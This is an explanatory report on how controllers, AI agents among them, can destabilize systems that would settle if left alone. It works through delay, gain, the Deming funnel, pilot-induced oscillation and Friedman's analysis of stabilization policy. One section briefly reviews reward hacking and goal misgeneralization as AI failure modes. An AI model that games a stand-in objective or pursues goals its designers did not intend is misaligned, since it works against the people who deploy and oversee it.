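# How active AI intervention can destabilize systems that are stable when left alone

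## Stable systems and what it means to destabilize one

Some systems recover from a disturbance by themselves. Hot coffee cools to room temperature, and a well-designed aircraft levels out after a gust. In control engineering, a controller is anything that monitors a system and acts on it to bring it to a desired state. Thermostats, pilots and central banks are controllers, and so are AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions in pursuit of a goal. Controllers usually help, but one that corrects too strongly, too late or based on a wrong model of the system can make it oscillate, or push it into a state it doesn't recover from, even though it would have settled if left alone.

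A shower is an everyday example. In *The shower equation*, Chris Budd (2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The hot water takes time to travel through the pipes, so the bather feels no change and turns the tap further. The water then arrives far too hot. The bather turns it down, overshoots again because of the same delay, and is soon standing in cold water. If the taps were right to begin with, and the water ran cold only because someone used the kitchen sink for ten seconds, a bather who stepped aside would have warm water again almost at once, whereas adjusting the taps could keep the temperature swinging for minutes. The management writer Peter Senge notes in *The Fifth Discipline* that the more drastically you turn the knobs, the longer you will take to reach the right temperature.

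This shower illustrates most of the vocabulary of control. The target is the temperature the bather wants, and the deviation is how far the water is from it. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines the state as the set of variables one needs to know now to predict what the system will do next. For the shower, that includes the water already in the pipes, which causes much of the trouble because the bather cannot feel it. Feedback means that two systems influence each other, as when the water temperature leads the bather to turn the tap, which changes the temperature. Gain is the size of the correction per unit of deviation, so a bather who gives the tap a full turn for a slight chill has a high gain. Delay is the time between a change in the system and the moment a correction for it takes effect. An overcorrection pushes the system past its target, so it needs another correction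 in the opposite direction, and a series of overcorrections is an oscillation.

Åström and Murray use an engineering definition of stability, in which bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. A shower whose temperature fluctuated forever within two degrees of its target would be stable by this definition. The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) uses a stricter one, in which the system must return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. Holling's definition is closer to the one used in this report. A system is stable when left alone if, after a small disturbance, it moves back toward its usual state without intervention.

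That definition covers only small disturbances. A larger one can cause collapse, a move into a much worse state from which the system does not return by itself. Holling describes grassland where shrubs and trees had established themselves at the expense of the grass. A 17-year experiment that varied the intensity of grazing showed that once the trees were big and dense enough to take up most of the moisture, removing the animals no longer brought the grass back, and somebody had to cut the trees. A system's resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it collapses. Ecologists and engineers have used the word in two senses, which the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) separates: how fast a system returns after a disturbance, and how much disturbance it can take before it shifts into another regime. The second sense is the useful one for collapse,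 since a system can return quickly from every small disturbance and still be close to the limit of what it can absorb.

### A system that loses a tenth of its deviation at each step

A very small model is enough to make these ideas exact. Let *x* be the deviation from target. If nobody acts, nine-tenths of it remains at the next step:

next *x* = 0.9 × *x*

Starting from 10, the deviation falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, and halves in about seven steps. The coffee cup in Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2009) behaves similarly, approaching room temperature without intervention. The model is stable because the multiplier is smaller than 1. In the terms of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems*, its pole lies inside the unit circle, which is an equivalent condition for a single variable.

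Change the multiplier to 1.1 and the same starting deviation goes 11, 12.1, 13.3. This system diverges when left alone, and refusing to act on it is the error. A controller that sees the deviation at once and takes away half a unit for every unit it sees turns the multiplier into 0.6, and the trouble fades within a few steps. Real machines of this kind exist. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) describes the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, whose deviations in some conditions grew at a rate of 6 per second. That means they doubled roughly every eighth of a second. Flying it by hand, he writes, would be like balancing a stick one foot long, and his summary of a controller failure on such a plane is "you eject or you die." He sets against it the Airbus A320, which also flies through computers but is stable. If its electronic controls fail in cruise, it can keep cruising,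 and the crew can bring it down with a weak mechanical backup. (Just before touchdown the same failure could be catastrophic, so even there the advice to do nothing has its limits.)

Adding a controller that removes two units for every unit of deviation changes the stable system's multiplier from 0.9 to −1.1. The deviation then runs 10, −11, 12.1, −13.3. These are the same sizes as in the diverging system without a controller, but they alternate from one side of the target to the other. In *On Governors*, a paper on the devices that regulate engine speed, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described four ways a disturbance can behave: it can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing ever wider or swing ever less. He accepted only the two shrinking kinds in a good governor. A controller with too high a gain can move a system from steady shrinking to widening swings, and the limit on the gain depends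 on the delay.

### The claim

The failure at issue occurs when an agent acts on a system that was stable when left alone, and the way it acts makes the outcome worse than the no-intervention baseline. This baseline is what would have happened had the agent not acted.

Oscillation alone does not show that a controller makes a system worse than leaving it alone. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step when nobody acts, and a controller removes a further 1.5 units per unit of deviation. It overshoots every time, giving deviations of 10, −6, 3.6, −2.2 and so on. Yet the absolute deviations add up to 25 over all steps, against 100 if nobody acts, so by this measure the clumsy controller is still better than nothing. It might not be better if deviations on one side of the target do more harm. Water six degrees too hot for a moment may do more harm than water nine degrees too cold, and then the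 total is the wrong measure. Any claim that intervention destabilizes a system therefore needs a stated measure of "worse".

The word "because" means that instability caused by bad luck doesn't count. If a second gust hits the aircraft while the pilot is correcting for the first, the baseline has to include that gust too. This is easy in a model, where one can run both histories with identical disturbances. Outside a model, nobody observes the history in which the agent stayed out, and much of the argument over any real intervention is about what that history would have been.

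"How the agent acted" covers the timing of its actions, the picture of the system it based them on, and their forcefulness. Forcefulness has three parts: how often the agent acts, how large its actions are per unit of deviation, and how many parts of the system it touches. A bather can adjust the tap every second or once a minute, slightly or by a full turn, and can leave the boiler alone or reset it too. High forcefulness is not a fault in itself. The X-29, for example, needed its computers to read its sensors and issue new commands 80 times a second.

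Many AI agents can also destabilize a whole market together, even when each one acts modestly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, describes many shopping agents that respond to the same prices. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large number of agents switch at once. The seller reacts, and all the agents then respond to that reaction. Each agent is seeking a good price for its customer, which is a sound goal, but the market can still oscillate or crash. Algorithmic trading has long had such loops, but according to the framework, their possible speed and scale outside trading are new.

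### Wrong goals, side effects and slips

Most writing on AI safety concerns a different failure, in which the agent pursues the wrong thing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reviews two well-known forms. In reward hacking, an agent scores well on a stand-in for what its designers want and badly on the real thing. In goal misgeneralization, a deployed agent pursues goals that conflict with those its training encoded. The remedy in both cases is a better goal. The bather in the shower already has the right goal, warm water, and still fails to get it, so a more accurate account of human preferences would not help.

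Flying offers a cleaner comparison, because two pilots can want the same landing and differ only in how they use the controls. AVweb's *Dissecting The PIO* (pilot-induced oscillation) describes a hypothetical aircraft whose nose has begun to pitch up and down on approach. One pilot returns the controls to the setting for a normal approach and holds them there, and the aircraft's own stability damps the motion. The other pushes firmly when the nose is high and pulls when it is low, and the swings grow until, in a bad case, the nosewheel snaps off. The second pilot's corrections seem sensible but come at the wrong time. AOPA's *Technique*, a flying column from the American association of private pilots, explains that a helpful force opposes the motion as the nose passes through level. At the top of the swing the nose is about to come down anyway, so a push there adds to the fall. Since few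 pilots can keep in step with the aircraft, the column advises holding the controls in neutral and letting a stable motion settle or, if the ground is near, easing in power and going around for another approach. According to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), mild oscillations of this sort can happen on any aircraft and most pilots have experienced them, while fully developed ones can be catastrophic.

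Delay alone can make a well-meant correction pointless. *Wink* (2026) presents a system that watches AI coding agents and sends them guidance when they go astray. The guidance improved their work overall, but it sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered. In those cases it was redundant. An agent that acts on a late message can overcorrect, as people do when a shower responds slowly to the tap.

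An intervention with a good goal can also do harm if it rests on a wrong assumption about how the system will respond. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tests interventions in which a second model, the critic, warns an AI agent that its run is heading for failure. Such a warning can rescue a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Replacing a generic warning with one written for the task reduced the harm with one agent model, Qwen-3-8B. With another, MiniMax-M2.1, it made results substantially worse, although one would expect a more specific warning to help.

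Side effects are also distinct from destabilization, which appears in the variable the agent is regulating. Marklund and his co-authors use the stock example of a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to do something else. The baseline test detects this harm because the world is worse than if nobody had switched the robot on, but the robot was never regulating the vase. The two problems overlap in practice because an agent that touches many parts of a system has more opportunities to cause side effects, and the impact measures that researchers developed for side effects may help with both.

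A stable system recovers from a single mistake, which is nearly what stability means. In the model, if a stray push adds 5 to the deviation, 4.5 of it remains at the next step and 4.05 at the step after that. Destabilization comes from a rule that the agent keeps applying, so that each correction creates the deviation that triggers the next. The exception is a system near the edge of collapse, where one push may be enough. This counts as destabilization by intervention if the push was that large because the agent's gain was too high, but it is better to call it an accident if the cause was a typing error, such as an extra zero.

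### When "left alone" means "left to its present managers"

The definition is harder to apply to a system that is stable only because people already look after it, such as an electricity network. Åström and Murray note that power is difficult to store, so production has to match consumption all the time, and controllers at many levels keep the two matched. "Left alone" can't mean that all of these controllers stop, because the network would then not be stable, and the claim would never apply to a grid or to most of the institutions where anyone is likely to put an AI agent.

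A definition of "left alone" has to say whose action is missing. Marklund and his co-authors define baseline value as the value attained if no agent is deployed, which includes the effects of whatever people would have gone on doing. In their toy example, human activity tends to move things toward a preferred square on a grid. The baseline is worth about 7.8 in total reward, with later rewards counting for less. About 4.1 of that comes from the good condition in which the agent would find the world, and the other 3.7 from improvements people would still have made. An agent that achieved 5 would look useful compared with a frozen world, but it would have done damage relative to the baseline.

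On this reading, if the present managers are making things worse, the baseline is a decline, and doing better than it proves little. Marklund and his co-authors regard such cases as contrived, which seems too dismissive, since people do run some institutions badly. But the baseline is only needed to judge whether the agent did harm, not whether the result is good.

Managed stability also differs from natural stability in ways that an agent can easily miss. Suppose the underlying multiplier is 1.1 and the operators remove a fifth of whatever deviation they see. The recorded deviations are then 10, 9, 8.1, exactly as if the system settled by itself. Now suppose the operators can remove at most 2 units in one step. Deviations below 20 still shrink, but if the system is pushed to 25, the deviation grows to 25.5, then to about 26, and keeps growing. The naturally stable system would have recovered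 from 25. Stein, writing about aircraft, makes the general point that an unstable system under a controller of limited strength is stable only locally. An agent that learned from quiet years would have no sign of where the limit lay.

In the same example, the effect of an idle agent depends on whether the operators are still working. While they are, the system stays at its baseline, but once the agent has replaced them, its inaction brings back the multiplier of 1.1. The Wright brothers' Flyer was unstable by design, and Åström and Murray point out that it would crash if the pilot let go of the stick. An agent controlling such a system can leave it alone only by handing control back, which requires someone who is still there and knows how to operate it.

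## How strong or late corrections cause oscillation

The bather in the shower responds to water that left the taps some time ago. One more term adds this to the small model above, in which a tenth of the deviation disappears at each step. Suppose the controller sees the deviation as it was *d* steps ago and removes *k* units for every unit it sees:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) − k · x(t−d) + noise

Here *k* is the gain, *d* is the delay, and the noise represents small random disturbances at every step. Without the noise, deviations die away if the gain is below a certain limit and grow if it is above that limit. The limit drops quickly as the delay gets longer.

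### The largest stable gain

With no delay, the controller changes the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.9 − k, where k is the gain. Deviations shrink as long as the new multiplier is between −1 and 1, so any positive gain below 1.9 works.

With a delay of one step, we can solve the equation by looking for deviations that change by a constant factor *r* at every step. This factor must satisfy r² = 0.9r − k, which has two solutions. The deviation dies out only if both are smaller than 1 in size. Once k exceeds about 0.2, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, so the deviation swings from side to side. The product of the two solutions is k, so each has size √k, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1.0.

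With a delay of two steps, the condition becomes r³ = 0.9r² − k, whose three solutions multiply to −k. At the stability limit, the two solutions that produce the oscillation each have size 1 and multiply to 1, so the third must be −k. Substituting r = −k gives k² + 0.9k = 1, or k ≈ 0.65.

Longer delays need a numerical solution. The table also gives the limit for a system with a multiplier of 1, which has no tendency to return and stays wherever the last disturbance pushed it. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* restates a known exact formula for that limit, 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

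| Delay (steps) | Largest stable gain, system that returns by itself | Largest stable gain, system that stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The system's own stability makes little difference at short delays but a large difference at long ones, where the last column falls toward zero while the middle column never falls below 0.1. To see why the middle column stays above that floor, let M be the largest deviation in either direction over the last d + 1 steps. The next deviation cannot be larger than 0.9M + kM, which is less than M whenever k is below 0.1. The same holds at each later step, so the deviations shrink however old the controller's information is.

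This is a case of what Åström and Murray call the small gain theorem. If two stable systems feed into each other, the loop is stable as long as the product of their gains is less than 1. A steady push of one unit per step eventually moves the model's deviation by 10, so the controller's gain has to stay under a tenth. The theorem ignores timing, so it is very conservative. At a delay of two steps, gains between 0.1 and 0.65 are also stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Still, if an agent doesn't know how late its information is, a tenth is the highest limit it can rely on, and even that limit exists only because the system tends to return to equilibrium on its own.

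The runs below all start from a deviation of 10. Three use a gain of 1.0 and differ only in the delay.

| Step | No controller | No delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | −10.7 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.0 | −7.7 | −11.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 | −18.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −13.8 |
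| 7 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.0 | −5.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 0.0 | −11.2 | 29.6 |

With no delay, the controller works very well. With a one-step delay, it is exactly at the limit of stability, and the deviation swings by about 11 in each direction forever. With a two-step delay, the deviation diverges. This starts at step 3, when the controller is still removing the original 10 from a deviation that has already shrunk. Lowering the gain to 0.3 makes the system stable even with the two-step delay. The deviation is then close to 1 by step 4, overshoots to about −2.6 and dies away, which is much better than having no controller.

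In the linear model, the swings of an unstable loop grow without end, but real systems have limits, and what happens at those limits depends on the system. Miśkiewicz and Ausloos, in *Influence of information flow in the formation of economic cycles*, simulate an economy in which companies merge or found new ones based on how crowded the market was at the last official announcement. When announcements come every two steps, the number of companies settles within about 20 steps from most starting points. At three steps it usually takes 70 to 100, and at four it takes thousands. At five or six the number cycles, and from seven on it can crash to zero. Unlike the linear model, this toy economy can collapse as well as oscillate when information is late. It also settles much more slowly as the gap between announcements approaches the length that produces cycles, which might serve as a warning to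 anyone measuring recovery times.

### Reacting to noise

A controller with up-to-date information can also do harm if it corrects for variation that is only due to chance. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, moving the funnel after each drop to try to bring the next marble closer. Deming called such adjustments, made without studying what causes the variation, "tampering".

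Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for positioning the funnel. Under rule 1, the funnel stays fixed above the target. Under rule 2, the person moves it from its current position the same distance as the last miss, in the opposite direction, which most people would consider correcting an error. Rule 3 makes the same correction but measures it from the target, so a marble that lands 3 cm to the right puts the funnel 3 cm left of the target, wherever the funnel was before. Rule 4 puts the funnel over where the last marble came to rest.

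Rule 1 is the best for a stable process, and a short calculation gives the cost of rule 2. Let the marbles scatter around the funnel's aim with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the person moves the funnel by a fraction k of the last miss. The funnel stays where it is put, so if it was off target by m, it is now off by (1 − k)m minus k times the last marble's scatter. The variance V of the funnel's position settles where V = (1 − k)²V + k², which gives V = k/(2 − k). The next marble adds its own scatter of 1, and the total is

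1 + k/(2 − k) = 2/(2 − k)

Full correction (k = 1) doubles the variance, which increases the typical distance from the target by 41%. A simulation in SPC for Excel's *Variation and the Funnel Experiment* shows a 40% increase. Correcting a tenth of each miss raises the variance by only 5%, but no fraction above zero reduces it. Rules 3 and 4 are worse because each drop adds another full unit of variance. Reshef writes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the system "explodes" under rule 3 and moves further and further from the target under rule 4.

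Adjusting real equipment in response to its results can also make those results more variable. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers fired a catapult at a target value. The shots varied most when the volunteers made whatever adjustments they felt were necessary after seeing results. The variation fell when they worked on the process itself, by keeping the catapult still during each launch and holding and releasing it the same way every time.

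The funnel experiment rests on an assumption that its admirers sometimes forget, which is that each miss is independent of the last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. The objection is sound, and the same calculation bears it out. Let the true aim also wander, by a random step at each drop with a tenth of the scatter's variance. The misses of a fixed funnel now grow without limit. Moving the funnel by 27% of each miss holds the variance at 1.37, which is the best that this kind of rule can do, while full correction gives 2.1. So the right fraction depends on how much of a typical miss will still be there next time, and somebody has to estimate that from records before deciding to adjust. (Ignoring small misses altogether is another option.)

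### Margins, and Bode's integral

Engineers rarely run a controller at its stability limit, because the real system always differs somewhat from the one they designed for. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. In the model with a delay of one step, a controller with a gain of 0.41 has a gain margin of 1.0/0.41, or about 2.4.

The phase margin does the same for timing. A late correction opposes a swing less, and one half a cycle late adds to it. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. It is measured at the frequency where a swing comes back around the loop at its original size. For the same controller, the margin is about 68 degrees of a 15-step cycle, or 2.8 steps. The loop would therefore stay stable with two more steps of delay but not with three, which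 agrees with the exact limits.

Åström and Murray consider gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable, while O'Reilly's *Process Control* recommends at least 2.5 and at least 60 degrees. A system can exceed both recommendations and still oscillate badly after its target changes, as Åström and Murray show with one that has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees. Small changes in gain and phase together would destabilize that system, although a change in either alone would have to be large.

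Stability depends on the gain of the whole loop, so a controller can lose its stability margin even if nobody changes it. In one analysis of internet traffic, senders slow down when a router drops their packets, but they learn of the drop only after a delay. If the link's capacity rises while the delay stays the same, the loop can become unstable, because each sender's unchanged rule now has a larger effect. Lowering the gain can also cause oscillation in some systems, called conditionally stable, which need their gain to stay above a minimum.

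Even a loop with generous margins has to pay for what it suppresses. Its sensitivity at a given frequency is the size of a swing with the controller divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that the controller removes nine-tenths of the swing, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles it. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode published a constraint on this number. For a system that is stable when left alone,

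∫ log |S(ω)| dω = 0

where S is the sensitivity, ω is the frequency and the integral runs over all frequencies. Where the controller reduces swings, the logarithm is negative, so it must be positive elsewhere. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the constraint to how much faster the system responds with the controller than without it.

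In the running model, a controller with no delay and a gain of 0.9 removes each deviation in one step. A constant push then has a tenth of the effect it would have on the system left alone, but a push that changes direction at every step has 1.9 times the effect. The controller amplifies every disturbance with a cycle shorter than about 5.7 steps and weakens slower ones.

In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of any. Some theorists replied that the dirt could be spread in a very thin layer over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein answered that hardware follows its design faithfully only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, and all of the dirt has to fit below it. Åström and Murray give a theoretical exception, a simple process whose controller reduces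 disturbances at every frequency, but it requires a loop whose response fades unusually slowly as the frequency rises.

Bode's integral also explains the funnel experiment. Independent noise contains all frequencies equally, so control multiplies its variance by the average of S² over all frequencies. If the logarithm of S averages zero, S² must average at least 1, and more than 1 if the controller has any effect. Feedback reduces total variance only when the disturbances are concentrated at the frequencies it suppresses.

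### When feedback is worth having

Most real disturbances are concentrated in that way. Temperatures, stocks and prices tend to wander slowly, and feedback is good at removing slow deviations. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) notes that feedback can also make good systems from bad components, follow commands and stabilize unstable systems. The two drawbacks it lists are that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system.

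Deviations in the running model also change slowly. With noise of variance 1 and no controller, their variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The next table gives the gain that minimizes the variance, and the gain above which the variance is higher than it would be without the controller.

| Delay | Best gain | Variance at best gain, compared with no intervention | Worse than no intervention above | Unstable above |
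|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 19% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 39% | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 54% | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A well-chosen gain cuts the variance by almost half even when the information is two steps old. The best gains are also less than half of the largest stable ones, so a cautious gain mostly performs well here too. An agent that is unsure how strongly its actions affect the system has a further reason to choose a low gain. For gains between the values in the last two columns, the loop is stable but the intervention still does harm. At a delay of two steps and a gain of 0.6, every individual deviation would die away, and the system would pass a stability test. It would still fluctuate more than if it were left alone, because new noise keeps arriving before the old swings have faded.

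Delay matters most in systems that are unstable when left alone, because they need feedback to remain stable. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 each step without feedback, the gain must exceed 0.1 to stop that growth. With a delay of one step, any gain between 0.1 and 1.0 stabilizes the system. At nine steps the range shrinks to between 0.1 and about 0.12, and at ten or more no gain works.

Bode's integral also sets a stricter limit for unstable systems. Its total is positive instead of zero, and it grows with the speed of the instability. Stein illustrates this with a broomstick balanced on a hand. Shorter sticks fall faster, but a person can react effectively only up to about two cycles per second. For sticks shorter than about a foot and a half, the unavoidable amplification rises steeply, and small imperfections are enough to make the stick fall.

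He applies the same calculation to the unstable X-29. Its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, or roughly six cycles per second. Any controller that performed as required at low frequencies would have to amplify disturbances at other frequencies by a factor of at least 1.75. With the instability set to zero, Åström and Murray's version of the formula gives a factor of 1.08. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable controller, and none was possible, so the X-29 flew under a special exemption with a phase margin below the military standard of 45 degrees.

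### What predicting the delay buys

A controller could compensate for late readings by estimating the present deviation from the old reading, the multiplier of 0.9 and the corrections it has made since. With a delay of one step, the estimate is 0.9 times the reading plus the effect of the last correction. If the model is right and there is no noise, acting on the estimate is as good as having no delay, and the limit on the gain returns to 1.9.

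After a single disturbance leaves a deviation of 10, a predicting controller with a gain of 0.9 waits one step for the measurement, then brings the deviation to exactly zero, where it stays. Prediction helps less with constant noise, because no model can predict disturbances that the controller has not yet measured. With a one-step delay, prediction lowers the variance from 39% to 34% of the no-intervention level, and with a two-step delay, from 54% to 47%.

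If the true delay is two steps but the controller still assumes one, the deviations run 10, 9, 8.1, −0.8, −0.7, −7.2, 0.1, −5.3, 5.9, and by step 13 they have passed 14 and are growing. If the reading is up to date but the controller treats it as one step old, it counts its own last correction twice, and the deviations diverge even faster. A predicting controller would need a gain below about 0.68 to stay stable with an error of one step in either direction. The simple controller with a gain of 0.41, which predicts nothing, stays stable until the true delay reaches four steps. A better model allows stronger corrections, which make an error in the model dangerous.

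The delay may also depend on the size of the correction. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so fast, so large corrections take longer than small ones, and an estimate of the delay based on small corrections would be too low for large ones. Stein simulated the effect of this speed limit on the X-29. The aircraft overshot small commands by about 100% and then settled. Slightly larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. Stein cites press reports that blamed the same mechanism for the crash of a Gripen fighter prototype in 1989.

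### Delayed punishment among learning agents

The controlled systems discussed so far follow fixed laws, but people and AI agents learn, and might exploit a slow regulator or adapt to it. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) examines this with an institution that punishes misbehavior based on old reports.

The study starts with an equation for a population in which some fraction behaves "radically". Radical behavior benefits those who engage in it, but an institution punishes it with a probability that rises with the radical fraction it observed some time ago. Prompt punishment gives a stable balance. With a delay, the balance is stable only while gain times delay stays below π/2, about 1.57, where the gain measures how strongly the population's behavior responds to a change in the observed fraction. Above that threshold, the radical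 fraction swings within bounds, and the swings grow with the delay. The limits in the last column of the first table follow nearly the same rule. For delays of two steps or more, multiplying the limit by the sum of the delay and half a step gives between 1.54 and 1.57.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. More radical choices brought higher rewards, and the institution punished agents according to an average alarm level from up to 20 steps earlier. Each run used one of three kinds of agent. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the current alarm signal, with no memory. The third kind used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent records how well each action has worked in each situation and updates that record from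 experience. The study counts a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at any time in the second half. The table gives the share of runaways among 50 runs.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

With reactive agents, 90% of runs were stable at a delay of two steps, but 62% ran away at three. The agents all turned radical at once when the alarm was low, and by the time punishment arrived, the next wave had already started. The fixed agents never ran away because they ignore the alarm, so there is no feedback loop to destabilize. The Q-learners came in between. Itkin's explanation is that they remember past punishment and so don't turn radical whenever the alarm is low. That is plausible, but randomness may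 also have helped. The Q-learners picked a random action 8% of the time, and the paper lists such randomness among the things that dampen oscillations. Even with no delay, fewer than half of the Q-learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs.

Runaways also became more common when the institution reacted more abruptly. With Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, they rose from 16% of runs when punishment increased gradually with the alarm to 64% when it switched on almost at once. Replacing the fixed institution with one that learned how hard to punish appeared to reduce runaways from 32% to 20%, though with 50 runs this difference could be due to chance, and more runs oscillated.

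The ranking of the three kinds of agent was the same on a denser network and under other definitions of a runaway, though the percentages changed a lot. With the threshold at 50% instead of 40%, the reactive agents' runaway rate at the longest delay was 64%. "Runaway" also overstates the result, since the average radical fraction in the second half never exceeded 30%.

The study supports a narrower claim than the one this report examines. In Itkin's equation, removing the institution lets radical behavior take over, because it has a higher payoff and nothing holds it back. Prompt punishment creates a balance that delays disrupt, as in the unstable system that operators hold steady. The results therefore support faster or gentler punishment, but they do not suggest that the population would do better with none.

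## Stabilization policy and caution under uncertainty

In stabilization policy, governments and central banks try to smooth out booms and recessions by changing interest rates, the money supply, taxes and spending. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether this makes economies steadier. Like the bather, policymakers act on old readings, and their changes take effect slowly. They also don't know exactly how strong their instruments are, and the public tries to guess what they will do next.

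### Friedman's variance condition

Milton Friedman gave the problem its simplest form in a 1953 essay, *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*. Let X be the fluctuation in national income that would have occurred without the policy, and let Y be the effect of the policy, including the late effects of earlier actions. Actual income fluctuates by X + Y, so its variance is

σ²(X+Y) = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

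where σX and σY are the standard deviations of X and Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. Policy lowers the variance only if

ρ < −σY / (2σX)

A policy that pushes in the right direction on average can therefore still increase variance. If its effects vary as much as the original fluctuation, it reduces variance only when its correlation with that fluctuation is below −0.5. An uncorrelated policy adds its own variance to the original. The table shows the resulting variance when the original variance is 1.

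| Size of policy effect, relative to the fluctuation | Correlation −0.9 | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

Suppose the correlation between a policy's effects and the fluctuations it is meant to offset is −0.5. If the policy's effects have half the standard deviation of those fluctuations, the policy removes a quarter of the variance. If the two standard deviations are equal, the variance is unchanged, and if the policy's is 1.5 times as large, the variance rises by 75%. For any negative correlation, the best ratio of the policy's standard deviation to that of the fluctuations is the correlation without its minus sign, and a policy more than twice that size increases the variance.

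Bad timing weakens the correlation quickly. If income followed a regular four-year cycle, a policy that mirrored it perfectly but took effect eight months late would have a correlation of −0.5 with it. At twelve months the correlation would be zero, and a policy of any size would do harm. Friedman thought real delays were about this long. Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, divide them into an inside lag, before the authorities respond to a disturbance, and an outside lag, before their response affects the economy. Across 18 peacetime business cycles since 1870, Friedman and Schwartz had found that growth in the money supply peaked an average of 16 months before business activity and bottomed out an average of 12 months before it. Models of interest rates give similar delays. According to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of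 Australia paper, a half-point cut raised US inflation by 0.1 percentage points after one year and 0.3 after two.

Friedman concluded that the central bank should increase the money supply at a fixed rate every year and stop reacting to the business cycle. In a passage reprinted in Macmillan's *Alternative Perspectives on Stabilization Policy*, he compared the economy to a car that needs no skilled driver, only some way to keep the passenger in the back from jerking the wheel. His no-intervention baseline still included a stabilizer. Under his 1948 plan, unemployment benefits would rise automatically in a recession, because he objected to changing the program in response to the cycle, not to the program itself.

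Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, call Friedman's variance result useless because it comes from a static model. Their model resembles the small one above, in which a fixed share of each deviation carries over to the next period. In their model, holding the policy instrument fixed is optimal only if nothing carries over, as in Deming's funnel, or if the policymaker doesn't care about the deviation. Chatelain and Ralf favor active policy because economic data always show some carry-over.

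Chatelain and Ralf go too far in dismissing Friedman's formula. It holds in any model, static or not, as long as Y includes the lingering effects of past actions. The formula does not explain where the correlation comes from, however, and Chatelain and Ralf's model makes a good correlation easy to achieve because its policymaker sees every deviation immediately and knows exactly what the instrument does. They do quote A. W. Phillips, an engineer who brought feedback control into economics. He warned in 1954 that a policy could look satisfactory in a static analysis and still "cause a previously stable system to become unstable".

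### Long lags and variable lags

Friedman described policy lags as "long and variable", and the length and the variability have different consequences. In *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, Cooper and Fischer (1972) studied the two separately in a model economy that is stable when left alone. In the model, each policy action has some effect immediately and the rest over later periods. The policymaker responds both to the size of the latest deviation and to how much it has just changed.

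If the lag is constant and the policymaker knows it, a slower instrument calls for stronger action. Suppose half of each deviation carries over to the next period and policy takes four periods to work on average. Their formula then prescribes one unit of policy per unit of deviation, plus four units per unit of recent change. If policy takes one period on average, the response to recent change falls from four units to one. In both cases the rule removes everything except the newest disturbance. This is possible because each action has some immediate effect, unlike a turn of the shower tap.

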